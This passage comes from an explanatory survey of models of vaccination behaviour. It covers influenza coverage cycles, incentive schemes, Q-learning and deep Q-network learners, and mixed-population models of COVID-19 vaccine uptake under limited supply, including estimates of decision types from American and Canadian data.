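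Changes in the virus would shorten the cycle further. Vardavas and colleagues deliberately kept R0 fixed at 2.5 to show that people's decisions alone can produce mild and severe years. If coverage stood at 55% and a strain with an R0 below about 2.2 arrived, no epidemic would occur and coverage would collapse at once, long before chance would have raised it to 60%. They also tested the occasional arrival of a pandemic strain with an R0 of 10, and the cycles kept the same general form.

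The model fits seasonal influenza less well. With an R0 of 1.3 and a memory of 0.7, coverage would move between about 16% and 23%, far below actual coverage in the United States. Many Americans presumably get vaccinated for reasons other than a recent illness or epidemic.

Even so, the result challenges the equilibrium calculation, in which coverage rises to the threshold if the vaccine has no drawbacks. Here the vaccine carries no risk, and coverage reaches the threshold but cannot stay there, because people treat a winter without an epidemic as proof that they did not need the vaccine.

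### Habitual vaccinators and habitual abstainers

Total coverage climbs smoothly, but Vardavas and colleagues found that individuals split into two groups instead of all drifting towards a 60% chance of vaccinating. One group is almost certain to vaccinate and the other almost certain not to, with few people in between.

The split occurs because either choice usually seems right afterwards. Below the threshold there is an epidemic every season, so vaccinated people always feel justified. Someone with a 60% chance of vaccinating who does so five seasons running ends with a chance of 93%. Most unvaccinated people also feel justified, because epidemics near the threshold are small. Someone with a 40% chance who skips the vaccine for five seasons and stays well ends with 7%. Only the few unvaccinated people who fall ill become more likely to vaccinate. Everyone has the same memory and adaptability,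 so the differences in habit come entirely from early choices and luck.

The collapse then comes from the habitual vaccinators. After a season with no epidemic, their chance of vaccinating drops from nearly 100% to 70%, while the abstainers' chance is already so low that it can barely fall. A survey taken just before the collapse would show a stable population of committed vaccinators, with no sign of the coming drop.

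A longer memory makes the collapse smaller and rarer. Coverage would fall to 54% with s = 0.9, but to 18% with s = 0.3. By Breban and colleagues' formula, a population of 100,000 with s = 0.9 would cross the threshold about once a century. In the simulations, epidemics were milder when people remembered their past experience and readily adapted their decisions to it.

### Free years, family schemes and long-lasting vaccines

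Vardavas and colleagues tested two incentives. In the first, anyone who pays for one vaccination gets free vaccinations for the next y years. Participants take every free vaccination but keep updating their score, and when the y years end they use it to decide whether to enrol again.

| Programme | Effect on epidemics |
|---|---|
| No incentive | A severe epidemic about every 35 years, then smaller ones each season |
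| 3 free years | Much milder epidemics, but more frequent |
| 15 free years | Long quiet periods, with a severe epidemic about every 15 years |
| Free vaccination for the family of anyone who pays | Similar to no incentive, but severe epidemics are more frequent |

The fifteen-year scheme prevents epidemics in most seasons, but severe ones occur more than twice as often as with no scheme. A habitual vaccinator who enrols and then sees no epidemic has only a 0.3% chance of enrolling again after sixteen seasons. With three free years, the chance after four seasons without an epidemic is still 24%. Participants also leave and rejoin at different times, and those who fall ill after leaving soon return, so coverage never falls far.

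Breban and colleagues found that the scheme changes the pattern only if it lasts long enough. With the same memory and risk values, coverage still rises slowly to the threshold when the scheme offers one or two free years, but three free years produce a regular six-season cycle that small random variations do not disrupt.

The scheme's benefit comes from fixing people's choices for several years. Cost plays no part in the decision, so nobody in the model enrols because the later doses are free. The model also assumes that everyone completes the course. Real participants could stop after a quiet winter, which would weaken the effect, but a real discount might also attract people whom the model leaves out.

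The family scheme does harm because one person decides for the whole household. The population then contains fewer independent decisions, so chance variations in coverage are larger and coverage crosses the threshold sooner. The formula gives a cycle about 19% shorter for families of eight in a population of 100,000, but only 7% shorter for families of four in a country of 300 million. The scheme also cannot attract extra people in the model, so this is weak evidence against offering free vaccines to families.

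Vardavas, Breban and Blower (2010), in *A universal long-term flu vaccine may not prevent severe epidemics*, applied the same reasoning to a future vaccine against many strains. Protection that lasts three or four years works like the short commitment and leads to small, frequent epidemics, while protection that lasts eight to twelve years leads to rare, severe ones. Many people vaccinate together after a severe epidemic, so they also lose protection together and decide again when the last epidemic barely affects their scores. Vardavas and colleagues recommend that any such vaccine come with yearly reminders of the risk. Because the severity depends on this synchronisation, spreading first doses over several years would make the epidemics less severe.

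### How people judge a quiet winter

In the basic model people learn only whether there was an epidemic. Breban (2011), in *Health Newscasts for Increasing Influenza Vaccination Coverage*, asked what would happen if the news also reported the infection risk or the coverage. Vaccinated people then give their decision a score F between 0 and 1, depending on what they hear, and coverage below the threshold settles where

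p(1 − F) = (1 − p)q(p)

The left side is the share of the population that loses confidence in the vaccine, and the right side is the share that learns its value by falling ill.

Breban proved that coverage cannot stay above the threshold if vaccinated people are less than fully satisfied in seasons without an epidemic. Their willingness to vaccinate falls in those seasons, and no unvaccinated people fall ill and become more willing to offset the decline. The result does not depend on the memory parameter or the exact shape of the risk curve.

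Breban also concluded that richer news could steady coverage and suppress severe epidemics. The equations support the first part better than the second. Using the straight-line risk of the 2007 model, coverage settles at these levels:

| What the news reports | How vaccinated people use it | Steady coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Infection risk | Credit the vaccine in proportion to the risk | 34% |
| Coverage | Credit it more when fewer others vaccinate | 40% |
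| Both | Also value the protection they gave to others | 42% |
| Both | Credit it only in proportion to total cases | 33% |

With a memory of 0.7, coverage in the basic model falls to 42% in its worst season and is higher in all others. Better information would thus replace an occasional severe epidemic with one at least about as large every year. Better information lowers coverage because vaccinated people who know that an epidemic was small no longer fully credit the vaccine for keeping them uninfected. Breban's condition for preventing the severe epidemics is that the steady coverage must be above the level to which coverage would otherwise collapse. When the news reports only the infection risk, this requires a memory below about 0.57, because coverage collapses further when people forget quickly.

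*Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a rule that avoids the problem, the "aspiration game", in which people change their choice if their payoff falls short of a level they hope for. Suppose every resident of the town accepts any payoff above −0.25. Vaccinated people, who get −0.2, and unvaccinated people who stay healthy are both content, so only those who fall ill change. If half the town vaccinates, about 19% of all residents catch the disease and switch. This raises coverage to 69%, where it stays because nobody is dissatisfied. If the residents hoped for −0.1, everyone who vaccinated one season would skip the vaccine the next.

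Whether learning from experience sustains herd immunity therefore depends on how vaccinated people judge a winter in which they stayed healthy. They tend to stop vaccinating if they ask whether the vaccine was necessary, and to continue if they ask whether the result was acceptable.

### Q-learning with four neighbours

Vardavas and colleagues keep one score per person. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis*, McWhorter and Fu (2025) instead let people learn separately for different surroundings. Each person in their network has four neighbours and sees how many of them are vaccinated. That number, from 0 to 4, is the person's "state". For each state, the person stores one value for vaccinating and one for not, so ten numbers record everything they have learned.

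This method is Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and the stored numbers are Q-values. After each season the person updates the value of the action they took in the state they were in:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + d × best Q in the next state)

The payoffs are the same as in the copying models (−c, −1 or 0). The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, so a larger 1 − α means longer memory. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the person gives to future payoffs.

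To choose, the person compares the two values for the current state and vaccinates with probability

exp(Q_vaccinate/T) / [exp(Q_vaccinate/T) + exp(Q_not/T)]

This is the logit rule, with the sensitivity k replaced by 1/T. The temperature T measures how random the choices are. At T = 0.01, the lowest setting, a person whose Q-values differ by 0.1 picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time. At T = 0.14, the same person picks it 67% of the time.

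Suppose α = 0.1, d = 0.8, T = 0.01 and c = 0.1, and a person with four vaccinated neighbours values skipping the vaccine at −0.40 and taking it at −0.42. They skip it with probability 88%. If they stay well and the best value in the next state is also −0.40, the value of skipping rises to −0.392. If they fall ill, it drops to −0.492, and they will almost certainly vaccinate the next time they have four vaccinated neighbours. One illness lowers the value of skipping by more than ten healthy seasons would raise it, because illness costs ten times as much as the vaccine.

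McWhorter and Fu found a split similar to the one in the influenza model. In any given state, nearly everyone vaccinates with a probability close to 0 or 1, and the share of abstainers grows with the number of vaccinated neighbours. They attribute this to payoffs that are linear in the probability of vaccinating, so that one extreme is always best. The settings also push people to extremes. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.03 between the values of the two actions is enough for a 95% preference, and the simulation that showed the split used α = 1, so each new result replaces the previous one for that state and action.

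### Do the learners find the optimum?

McWhorter and Fu set R0 to 12, which makes the critical coverage 11/12, or 91.7%. In one set of their simulations, averaged over 100 runs of 10,000 seasons, coverage settled at 91.3% and epidemics almost disappeared. They conclude that people learn the optimal strategy, in which just enough of them vaccinate to prevent an epidemic.

The two figures are close, but free-riders would end up in nearly the same place. With R0 = 12 and c = 0.1, the equilibrium formula for a well-mixed population gives

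p* = 1 + ln(0.9)/(12 × 0.1) = 91.2%

The result is nearer to the equilibrium than to the threshold. But when a disease is very contagious and the vaccine is cheap, the equilibrium and the optimum are only half a percentage point apart, so the simulation cannot show that learning overcomes free-riding. McWhorter and Fu also report an average cost slightly below that of vaccinating everyone, which is evidence for the optimum, but the two outcomes differ in cost by less than 0.01 per person.

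In their other simulations, coverage falls as the relative cost rises, whereas the group optimum stays at the threshold for any vaccine that costs less than infection. Coverage also does not follow the curve 1 − 1/R0. At low temperature it levels off near 92% for very contagious diseases, and it stays above zero when R0 is below 1, where no vaccination is needed.

The network further complicates the comparison, because a person with four neighbours cannot infect twelve people. The 12 is β/γ times three, the number of neighbours left after the one who passed on the infection, and it counts repeated contacts with the same person. At the rates in this simulation, an infected person would infect about 2.6 of those three. If the links were random and vaccinated people were scattered evenly, coverage of about 62% would stop an epidemic. The simulated population would then be vaccinating far more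 than either self-interest or the group optimum requires.

The excess may arise because people rarely experiment. At the lowest temperature, a person who has come to think that skipping the vaccine is worse by 0.1 will skip it only about once in 22,000 seasons, and the runs lasted 10,000 seasons. Someone who fell ill early on, when epidemics were large, may never find out that it has become safe to stop getting vaccinated.

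People's memory of their own past seasons may also explain part of the hysteresis. When McWhorter and Fu gradually raised the cost of vaccination from a subsidised level, where everyone vaccinated, coverage stayed high for longer than the new cost would justify. When they lowered the cost again, coverage was slow to return. This hysteresis disappeared at high temperatures, where people often try both options. In the copying model of Fu and colleagues (2025), hysteresis arose mainly because the vaccine was leaky, but here the vaccine is perfect and the delay comes from memory.

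McWhorter and Fu conclude that health authorities should act early, because people who have learned to vaccinate keep doing so for a while when costs rise, and those who have learned to refuse are slow to come back when costs fall. This pattern is plausible, but the model probably exaggerates the delay, because people in it discover that the vaccine has become cheaper only by taking it. Real people can hear about a price cut or a reassuring safety study without being vaccinated. McWhorter and Fu also attribute the gap in uptake between rising and falling costs partly to how long learning takes, so the gap might narrow if each cost lasted longer.

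They found another loop when they varied the discount factor d. Coverage hardly changed as d approached 1, then jumped at exactly 1. The jump is harder to interpret as foresight, because foresight should matter little for a yearly vaccine. At d = 1 the formula sums all future costs without discounting, so the Q-values have no finite level to settle at.

### Mixing experience with copying

Real people probably use both their own history and other people's. Kan, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Double-edged sword role of reinforcement learning based decision-makings on vaccination behavior*, mixed the two kinds of learner in one population. Some people copied a neighbour by the Fermi rule, with a selection strength of 10. The rest used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from information about the person, their neighbours and the whole population. The simulations used two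 artificial networks and one built from real email contacts, and ran for 2,000 seasons, with training in the first 1,500.

When the relative cost of vaccination was low or moderate, having more learners raised coverage and made epidemics smaller. In the network with a few highly connected people, this held for relative costs up to about 0.6 or 0.8, depending on how contagious the disease was. When everyone was a learner and the cost was 0.1, more than 95% of people vaccinated at every level of connectedness. The gain came mainly from people with few contacts, whom copying had left largely unvaccinated. At a cost of 0.9 the effect reversed, and almost no one vaccinated when everyone was a learner.

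The town suggests why the effect changes direction. The table compares copying, at a selection strength of 10, with maximising payoffs.

| Relative cost c | Coverage, payoff maximisers | Coverage, copying with b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 33% |

Replacing copiers with people who respond accurately to payoffs would therefore raise coverage when the vaccine's cost is low and lower it when the cost is high. Kan and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations, although the effect switched from raising coverage to lowering it at a higher cost.

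Nearly everyone vaccinated when the cost was low, even though any one person in such a population would do better without the vaccine. This is probably because the learners are not independent. They all use the same neural network, trained on their pooled experience, so people in similar positions make the same choice, and one person cannot learn to free-ride while the others vaccinate. The result therefore applies more to a population that follows common advice than to individuals who learn from their own seasons.

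In other models, each person draws on both memory and imitation. *Reinforcement learning relieves the vaccination dilemma* (Lu, Wang and others, 2023) uses one parameter to set the balance between the two, according to McWhorter and Fu. In *Exploring voluntary vaccination with bounded rationality through reinforcement learning*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues, people learn which of the two to rely on. McWhorter and Fu report that both models, like that of Kan and colleagues, switch between a vaccinating and a non-vaccinating state as the parameters change, so any relief from the vaccination dilemma depends on the parameter values.

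Memory can raise coverage in such a mixture because it makes people less likely to copy free-riders who were lucky enough to avoid infection. With c = 0.2 and a selection strength of 10, coverage in the town stays at 48% when residents copy one another. If vaccinated residents relied on their own scores instead, they would see an epidemic every winter and keep vaccinating, and coverage would climb towards 60%. The advantage lasts only until the epidemics stop, when they also begin to conclude from their own experience that the vaccine is unnecessary.

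## Combining decision types under a limited vaccine supply

When COVID-19 vaccination began in December 2020, many more people wanted a dose than could get one. In the models so far, anyone who decides to get vaccinated does so at once, but in a shortage, uptake also depends on deliveries and on how many other people are looking for a dose.

*Revealing decision-making strategies of Americans in taking COVID-19 vaccination* (Aghaeeyan, Ramazi and Lewis, 2024) models a population of myopic rationalists, success-based learners and vaccine refusers with a limited vaccine supply. The model covers only the first dose.

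### From wanting a dose to getting one

The model first counts the seekers, the unvaccinated people who currently want a dose. Let a be the share of the population who are rationalists and b the share who are learners. M and L are the shares who are rationalists and learners with a dose already, so coverage p is M + L. The payoff gain from vaccinating, g, is the same for everyone. If g is positive,

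seeking rationalists = a − M

seeking learners = (b − L) × p × g

If g is zero or negative, nobody seeks a dose. Refusers never do.

Rationalists all seek a dose whenever the gain is positive, however small. A learner must first meet someone vaccinated, which happens with probability p, and then seeks a dose with a probability proportional to the gain. Aghaeeyan and colleagues set the constant of proportionality to 1, so the probability of seeking a dose after such a meeting is g.

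If there are more seekers than doses, the model shares the doses among them at random. In each group,

weekly uptake = κ × seekers in the group × min(1, supply/demand)

where supply is the number of doses available, demand is the number of seekers in both groups, and κ is the maximum rate of vaccination. The last factor is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of supply to demand. It equals 1 when there is enough for everyone and a quarter when 200 people seek 50 doses.

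The payoff gain has four parts:

g = benefit of vaccination without any disease − perceived risk of side effects + protection from illness + protection from death

The first part includes social pressure and access to places that turn unvaccinated people away. Worry about side effects declines over time, as it did in American surveys. The last two parts rise and fall with weekly cases and deaths per person, taken from official records. The model therefore has no epidemic equation, and vaccination in it does not reduce infection.

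The last two parts are also tiny. Aghaeeyan and colleagues value a life at 1, so 20,000 deaths a week in a country of 330 million add about 0.00006 to the gain. A cap on the weight of illness keeps cases from adding more than deaths do. If g is as large as 0.1, nearly all of it must come from the first two parts, so people in the model have almost no reason to free-ride when cases fall.

*Identifiability Analysis of Vaccination Decision-Making Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan, Lewis and Ramazi, 2024) generalizes the model to any number of groups, each with its own payoff gain. The gains can change at known dates, such as when a government announces vaccine certificates. Here, refusers are groups whose gain never rises above zero during the campaign, so a large enough incentive could turn them into seekers. The simpler model fixes the share of refusers in advance, using survey estimates of strong hesitancy.

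### A town with 50 doses a week

Suppose the town of 1,000 receives a new vaccine with lasting protection. The town has 500 rationalists, 400 learners and 100 refusers. The payoff gain stays at 0.1, and κ is one per week, so a seeker waits a week on average even when doses are plentiful. The town receives 50 doses a week and uses them as they arrive.

At the start nobody is vaccinated, so learners have nobody to copy and all the doses go to rationalists. The learners' share of the doses grows slowly as coverage rises and fewer rationalists are still waiting.

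| Coverage | Rationalists seeking a dose | Learners seeking a dose | Learners' share of the doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 25% | 254 | 10 | 4% |
| 40% | 114 | 15 | 12% |
| 50% | 35 | 18 | 34% |

At 25% coverage, for example, about 264 people want that week's 50 doses. Each has a 19% chance of getting one, so about 48 doses go to rationalists and two to learners. By the time half the town is vaccinated, learners have received about 35 of the 500 doses.

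The shortage ends in week 10, at about 50% coverage, when seekers no longer outnumber doses. The remaining rationalists vaccinate within a few weeks, and the pace then depends on the learners. At 50% coverage, a learner vaccinates at a rate of 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05 a week. Half of the remaining learners vaccinate in about 11 weeks, rather than the 14 or so (ln 2 divided by 0.05) it would take at a constant rate, because each new vaccination gives the others one more person to copy.

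More doses would speed up vaccination in the town before week 10 but make no difference afterwards. Learners respond to coverage and the payoff gain. If the gain doubled to 0.2 in week 10, perhaps because of good news about side effects, the town would reach 80% coverage about nine weeks sooner. Rationalists would not react to the news, because their gain was already positive.

Deliveries in the early weeks still matter to learners because they determine how soon there are vaccinated people to copy. The table shows how long the town takes to reach three levels of coverage.

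| Doses delivered each week | Weeks to 50% | Weeks to 70% | Weeks to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 29 |
| 25 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Halving deliveries from 50 to 25 doses a week delays 50% coverage by ten weeks and 80% coverage by eleven. The town never makes up this delay, although by then it has all the doses it needs.

### What a shortage hides

A second town has 700 rationalists, 200 learners and 100 refusers, and also receives 50 doses a week. Uptake is the same in both towns for the first ten weeks because both use every dose that arrives. In the first town it then falls to about 20 a week by week 13, while in the second it stays at 50 until about week 14. During a shortage, total uptake equals the number of doses delivered, so it shows that demand is larger than supply but not how people decide.

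Real uptake followed deliveries in this way. Aghaeeyan and colleagues found that the number of first doses given each week in the United States depended heavily on supply in the first months. In *The majority of Canadians likely behaved as myopic rationalists*, Aghaeeyan, Ramazi and Lewis (2024) report that uptake in Canada also followed the pattern of dose distribution. Deliveries and vaccinations were measured, but nobody recorded how people decided, so the finding that rationalists took most of the early doses and learners set the later pace is inferred from the model.

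Xu, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2026), in *Population-level behavioral and structural drivers of COVID-19 vaccine uptake in the US*, fitted a different model to the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Weekly uptake is the smaller of the state's vaccination capacity and the demand from eligible unvaccinated people. Demand has a constant part, a part that grows with reported cases, and a part that changes with coverage.

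Uptake and capacity had a correlation of 0.82 over roughly the first 15 weeks, partly because of how Xu and colleagues defined capacity. They had no reliable weekly record of it, so they used the highest uptake so far, which equals current uptake whenever uptake reaches a new high. The delivery records in the American and Canadian studies are better evidence of a shortage because they do not depend on uptake in this way.

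The evidence for learners is less clear in the later weeks. Xu and colleagues found that in most states, higher coverage went with slower uptake among the remaining eligible people, whereas in the learner equation coverage speeds uptake. They suggest that eager people vaccinated first, leaving a more reluctant group, and that this effect may have been stronger than social influence.

However, the first town would show the same pattern even though its learners copy others. Between weeks 10 and 13, its coverage rises from 50% to 59%, while weekly uptake falls from 10% of the unvaccinated to 5% because the rationalists run out. The negative effect of coverage is therefore compatible with copying but is not evidence for it.

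Two other results from Xu and colleagues point to weaknesses in the mixed model, in which cases hardly affect the payoff gain. In weeks 16 to 45, changes in uptake followed changes in reported cases more closely than anything else in their model. A rise in cases was associated with more vaccination in 38 states, or 22 after they adjusted for trends and seasons.

The mixed model also allocates doses at random, while states offered them first to older and high-risk people. Xu and colleagues' model explained 72% of the variation in uptake on average, but only 64% when they ignored these eligibility rules. A model without the rules could misclassify a young rationalist who is waiting to become eligible as a learner.

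### Does scarcity change demand?

In the mixed model, a shortage delays vaccination but does not directly affect whether people want the vaccine. Game theory and experiments both suggest that a shortage might directly affect whether people want it.

People may prefer to wait and see how others fare with a new vaccine. Pejó and Biczók (2021), in *Games in the Time of COVID-19*, describe an earlier model whose Nash equilibrium is to "wait and see", because people who delay benefit from herd immunity and from the safety information that early vaccinators provide. This is another form of free-riding, since everyone learns from the risk that early vaccinators take.

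Whether it is better to wait depends on how quickly information about the vaccine's harm arrives. Suppose a vaccine has a 90% chance of a cost of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a cost of 2, where infection costs 1. The expected cost of vaccinating now is 0.29. Someone who waits has a 2% chance of infection each week. If the vaccine turns out to be harmful, they stay unvaccinated and have a 50% chance of catching the disease later. If the information takes five weeks to arrive, the expected cost of waiting is about 0.22, less than that of vaccinating now. If it takes ten weeks, the expected cost of waiting is about 0.30, slightly more than that of vaccinating now.

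Safety information arrives more slowly in a shortage because fewer people can be vaccinated early, which makes waiting for it less attractive. But anyone who joins a long queue will probably see how others fare before their own turn. They lose little by joining, since they can still decline the dose.

*Evolutionary Vaccination Games with premature vaccines to combat ongoing deadly pandemic* (2021) builds this caution into the decision rule instead of deriving it from payoffs. In its model, people who follow the crowd vaccinate with probability βp, capped at 1, where p is vaccine coverage and β measures their willingness. Others also become more willing as coverage rises but later start to free-ride, so they vaccinate with probability βp(1 − p), which is highest at 50% coverage.

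If β is 1, the two groups behave almost alike at 10% coverage, with probabilities of 10% and 9%, but very differently at 90% coverage, with probabilities of 90% and 9%. It would therefore be hard to predict later free-riding from observations made during a shortage, when coverage is still low.

Forward-looking people would also consider how long they might wait for a dose. In Roy and colleagues' mean field game, each person chooses a vaccination rate within a fixed range. If the highest rate is 0.1 a week, the average wait is at least ten weeks, however many other people want a dose. With a shared supply, the wait depends on how many others want one. If 500 people seek 50 weekly doses, each has a 10% chance in a given week, and if half of them held back, the chance would be 20%. Someone who expects a wave of infection in two months therefore has a reason to start looking now, which adds to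 demand when doses are scarcest.

Experiments suggest an effect in the opposite direction. Georgia Gwinnett College reports two studies by Amy Fehl and colleagues, published in *Psychology & Marketing*. In one, 342 students imagined that they could get a COVID-19 vaccine while high-risk people had priority. Half read that local supplies were plentiful and half that they were limited. Interest was up to 15% lower among those who read that supplies were limited. In the other study, with 590 adults, willingness to get vaccinated fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale when the vaccine was scarce. It also fell among people whose chronic illnesses put them at high risk.

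Compassion seems to explain part of the result. People who felt more compassion for the most vulnerable were less willing to take a scarce dose. Fehl concluded that health messages should emphasize scarcity less.

The studies measured answers to imagined situations, and some participants may have meant only that they would let others go first. In the town, such reluctance would not slow the rollout at first, because even if a tenth of the rationalists held back, 450 people would still compete for 50 doses a week. Scarcity would do lasting harm if the reluctance continued after the shortage, or if high-risk people stepped aside.

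### Faster rollout or better priorities

A government with too few doses can try to deliver them faster or change who gets them first. A 2026 simulation, *Optimal Vaccination Policy in the Presence of Behavioral Response*, compares these options. Its SIR-type model also includes people who are infected but not yet infectious, and people who are vaccinated. In one version, contacts between people stay constant. In the other, recent deaths make people more cautious, and they reduce their contacts after a delay.

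The version with changing behaviour requires higher coverage and a faster rollout to suppress the epidemic. When the simulation divides the population into young and old, the order of vaccination still matters, but raising the rollout capacity generally saves more lives than changing which group is vaccinated first.

This simulation models caution about contacts, and the town example suggests a limit to the advice drawn from it. Extra capacity helps only while people are waiting for doses. If the town receives 50 doses a week, doubling deliveries from the start would bring 50% coverage forward by several weeks, but doubling them from week 11 would have no effect. By then, the money would be better spent on raising the payoff gain for learners.

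### Whether a mixed population settles

With a lasting vaccine, coverage cannot fall, so a mixed population must eventually settle. It may not settle when people can change their choice repeatedly, as they do with the influenza vaccine. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) gives an example with no equilibrium. The number of people who choose one of two options keeps moving between 25 and 32, because the imitators and one group of anticoordinators never stop switching.

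In *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) show that such fluctuations shrink to zero as the population grows. This extends their 2023 result for best-responders to populations that also include imitators, who copy the highest earner's choice. Conformists and nonconformists are their new names for coordinators and anticoordinators.

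In an example of this result, people can enrol for a free influenza shot, cancel and enrol again. Of these people, 69% are imitators, 19% are nonconformists and 12% are conformists. Enrolment keeps fluctuating in a community of 100, but the fluctuations are smaller with 200 people and smaller still with 400. In a very large population, enrolment settles at about 28.6%.

Part of the reason is that 100 people cannot have an enrolment of 28.6%. If 28 have enrolled, that is too few for the conformists, who stay only if enrolment is at least 28.1%. If 29 have enrolled, the highest earner is someone who has not enrolled, so the imitators start to leave. A larger community can get closer to the balance between the two groups.

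*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) proves the same for populations made up only of imitators, which tend to settle less readily than best-responders. It allows payoffs to change nonlinearly with the number of people choosing an option, whereas the result for mixed populations requires linear payoffs. The town's infection risk is nonlinear, so the mixed-population result does not strictly apply to it.

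Aghaeeyan and Ramazi conclude that large swings in real enrolment probably have outside causes, such as surges of infection, policy changes or supply disruptions. Like the 2023 result, this conclusion assumes that people revise their decisions one at a time, but swings can also occur when many people revise together. A late delivery of influenza vaccine could combine the two causes, because it would disrupt supply and push many people to decide in the same few weeks.

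## Estimating the mix of decision-makers from uptake data

The numbers of rationalists and learners in the town are assumptions. In a real country nobody records how each person decides, so a modeller has to estimate the mix from weekly vaccination numbers. Aghaeeyan and colleagues did this for the first dose of the COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, and later for Canada, using their mixed model with a limited vaccine supply.

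### From weekly doses to an estimate

The researchers collected weekly counts of first doses, doses delivered, cases and deaths for each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 14 December 2020 to 31 October 2021. They left out children under 12, whose guardians usually decided for them. Official records combined all deliveries, so the researchers subtracted second doses and boosters to find how many doses were available to people getting their first.

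The payoff gain has the same four parts as before. In week t it is

g(t) = B − V t^λ + m C(t)/N + D(t)/N

where C and D are the week's cases and deaths and N is the population.

- B is the perceived benefit of vaccination without any disease, such as entry to places closed to unvaccinated people.
- V t^λ is the perceived risk of side effects. It starts at V and shrinks over time because λ is negative. With λ = −0.5, for example, it would halve by week 4 and halve again by week 16. Aghaeeyan and colleagues estimated λ for each state from a Census Bureau survey that asked repeatedly about side effects.
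- m C(t)/N is the perceived protection from illness, where m is the weight people give to a case.
- D(t)/N is the perceived protection from death. Its weight is 1 because the model sets the value of a life at 1 and assumes people thought one dose prevented every death. An estimate of the actual figure was 85%.

The unknowns are B, V, m, the maximum vaccination rate κ and the share of rationalists among non-refusers. For any set of values, the model predicts how many people get a first dose each week. Aghaeeyan and colleagues fitted the values by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared differences between these predictions and the actual numbers. They ran the search five times per state from different random starting points and kept the best result.

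Squaring the errors gives the busiest weeks the most influence. A 10% error adds 25 to the total in a week with 50 vaccinations but only 1 in a week with 10. The slow weeks after the shortage therefore count for less, even though they provide most of the information about learners.

Aghaeeyan and colleagues measured the uncertainty in their estimates by bootstrapping. For each state, they made 500 artificial data sets by adding randomly chosen errors from the original fit to the model's best curve. Errors in neighbouring weeks tended to be alike, so they first removed the part that earlier errors could predict. They then fitted the model to each artificial data set and took the range that held the middle 95% of the estimates. This range shows how precise an estimate is if the model is correct, so it can't be used to detect a wrong model.

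### The American and Canadian estimates

In the United States, 47% of people aged 12 and over (about 131 million of 279 million) behaved as myopic rationalists, another 47% behaved as success-based learners, and the other 6% were refusers. The share of rationalists ranged from 31% in Mississippi to 76% in Vermont and was above half in 15 states. No state's 95% interval was wider than 13 percentage points. In the fitted model, every rationalist had received a first dose by November 2021, as had more than half of the learners in each state.

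The average squared error rose by 616% when Aghaeeyan and colleagues assumed that everyone was a rationalist, and by 626% when they assumed that everyone was a learner. The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because in their equations nobody is vaccinated at the start and learners with nobody to copy never vaccinate. A population of learners alone was therefore bound to fit badly, unless the test assumed some early vaccinations. Both comparisons show that a mixture fits better than either type alone, but neither compares it with other kinds of mixture.

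A state's estimated share of rationalists had a correlation of 0.87 with its vaccine coverage, 0.82 with its Democratic vote in the 2020 presidential election and 0.74 with its education score. The correlation with coverage is partly a product of the method, because all the fitted rationalists vaccinate and their share therefore cannot exceed the state's final coverage. The fit did not use votes or education scores, but states that voted Democratic already had higher coverage, so these two correlations may not provide any further evidence about how people decide.

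The first preprint, *Revealing the unseen* (Aghaeeyan, Ramazi and Lewis, 2023), used data up to April 2022 on people aged 5 and over. It gave similar national shares but a different range across the states.

| | US, published study | US, first preprint | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 12 and over | 5 and over | 12 and over |
| End of the uptake data | October 2021 | April 2022 | November 2021 |
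| Myopic rationalists | 47% | 49% | 64% |
| Success-based learners | 47% | 45% | 26% |
| Vaccine refusers | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Lowest share of rationalists | 31%, Mississippi | 35%, Mississippi and Louisiana | 51%, Saskatchewan (provinces only) |
| Highest share of rationalists | 76%, Vermont | 74%, Vermont and Washington, D.C. | 74%, Prince Edward Island |

Aghaeeyan and colleagues used almost the same method in their Canadian study. They replaced the first two terms of the payoff gain with a constant, because allowing for changing worries about side effects did not improve the fit. The Canadian survey had measured those worries only five times. The researchers also defined refusers differently, as people still unvaccinated in June 2023.

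Some of the Canadian estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 30% to 61% for Alberta and from 3% to 85% for the Northwest Territories. The other intervals are at most 22 percentage points wide. The lowest estimate is 18%, for Nunavut.

Across the ten provinces, the share of rationalists had a correlation of 0.70 with average age and 0.34 with coverage. With ten data points, chance alone produces a correlation beyond about 0.63 in either direction one time in twenty, so only the link with age is fairly strong evidence of a pattern. That pattern may come from the rollout, however, because older people could get the vaccine first and the model treats people who vaccinate early as rationalists. Aghaeeyan and colleagues note this, and add that older Canadians are more often socially isolated, which would give them fewer people to copy.

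### What a perfect uptake curve can reveal

A model can fit uptake data well and still give meaningless estimates if different sets of parameter values produce the same curve. A parameter is identifiable if, assuming the model is exactly right, only one value is consistent with a perfect record of uptake.

The share of rationalists is identifiable because the two types leave different traces after the shortage ends. Weekly uptake is then

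κ × (remaining rationalists + remaining learners × coverage × payoff gain)

The first part shrinks at a constant rate, 63% a week in the town, while the second changes with coverage. A perfect uptake curve is therefore enough to work out how much of the uptake comes from each type, and so how many rationalists were still waiting when the shortage ended. To work back to the initial share of rationalists, Aghaeeyan and colleagues prove that two populations with different initial shares cannot end the same shortage with both the same uptake and the same number of rationalists still waiting. Their coverage may be equal on some day, but their whole curves cannot be identical.

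The proof assumes that supply is short at first and plentiful later, and that the payoff gain is positive for long enough. It also assumes that the modeller knows the population size and the share of refusers, and that the curves for deliveries, cases and deaths are smooth.

In a later paper on identifiability, Aghaeeyan and colleagues extended the analysis to their version of the model with several groups. The groups' gains may change only at known dates, and the shortage must end before the first change.

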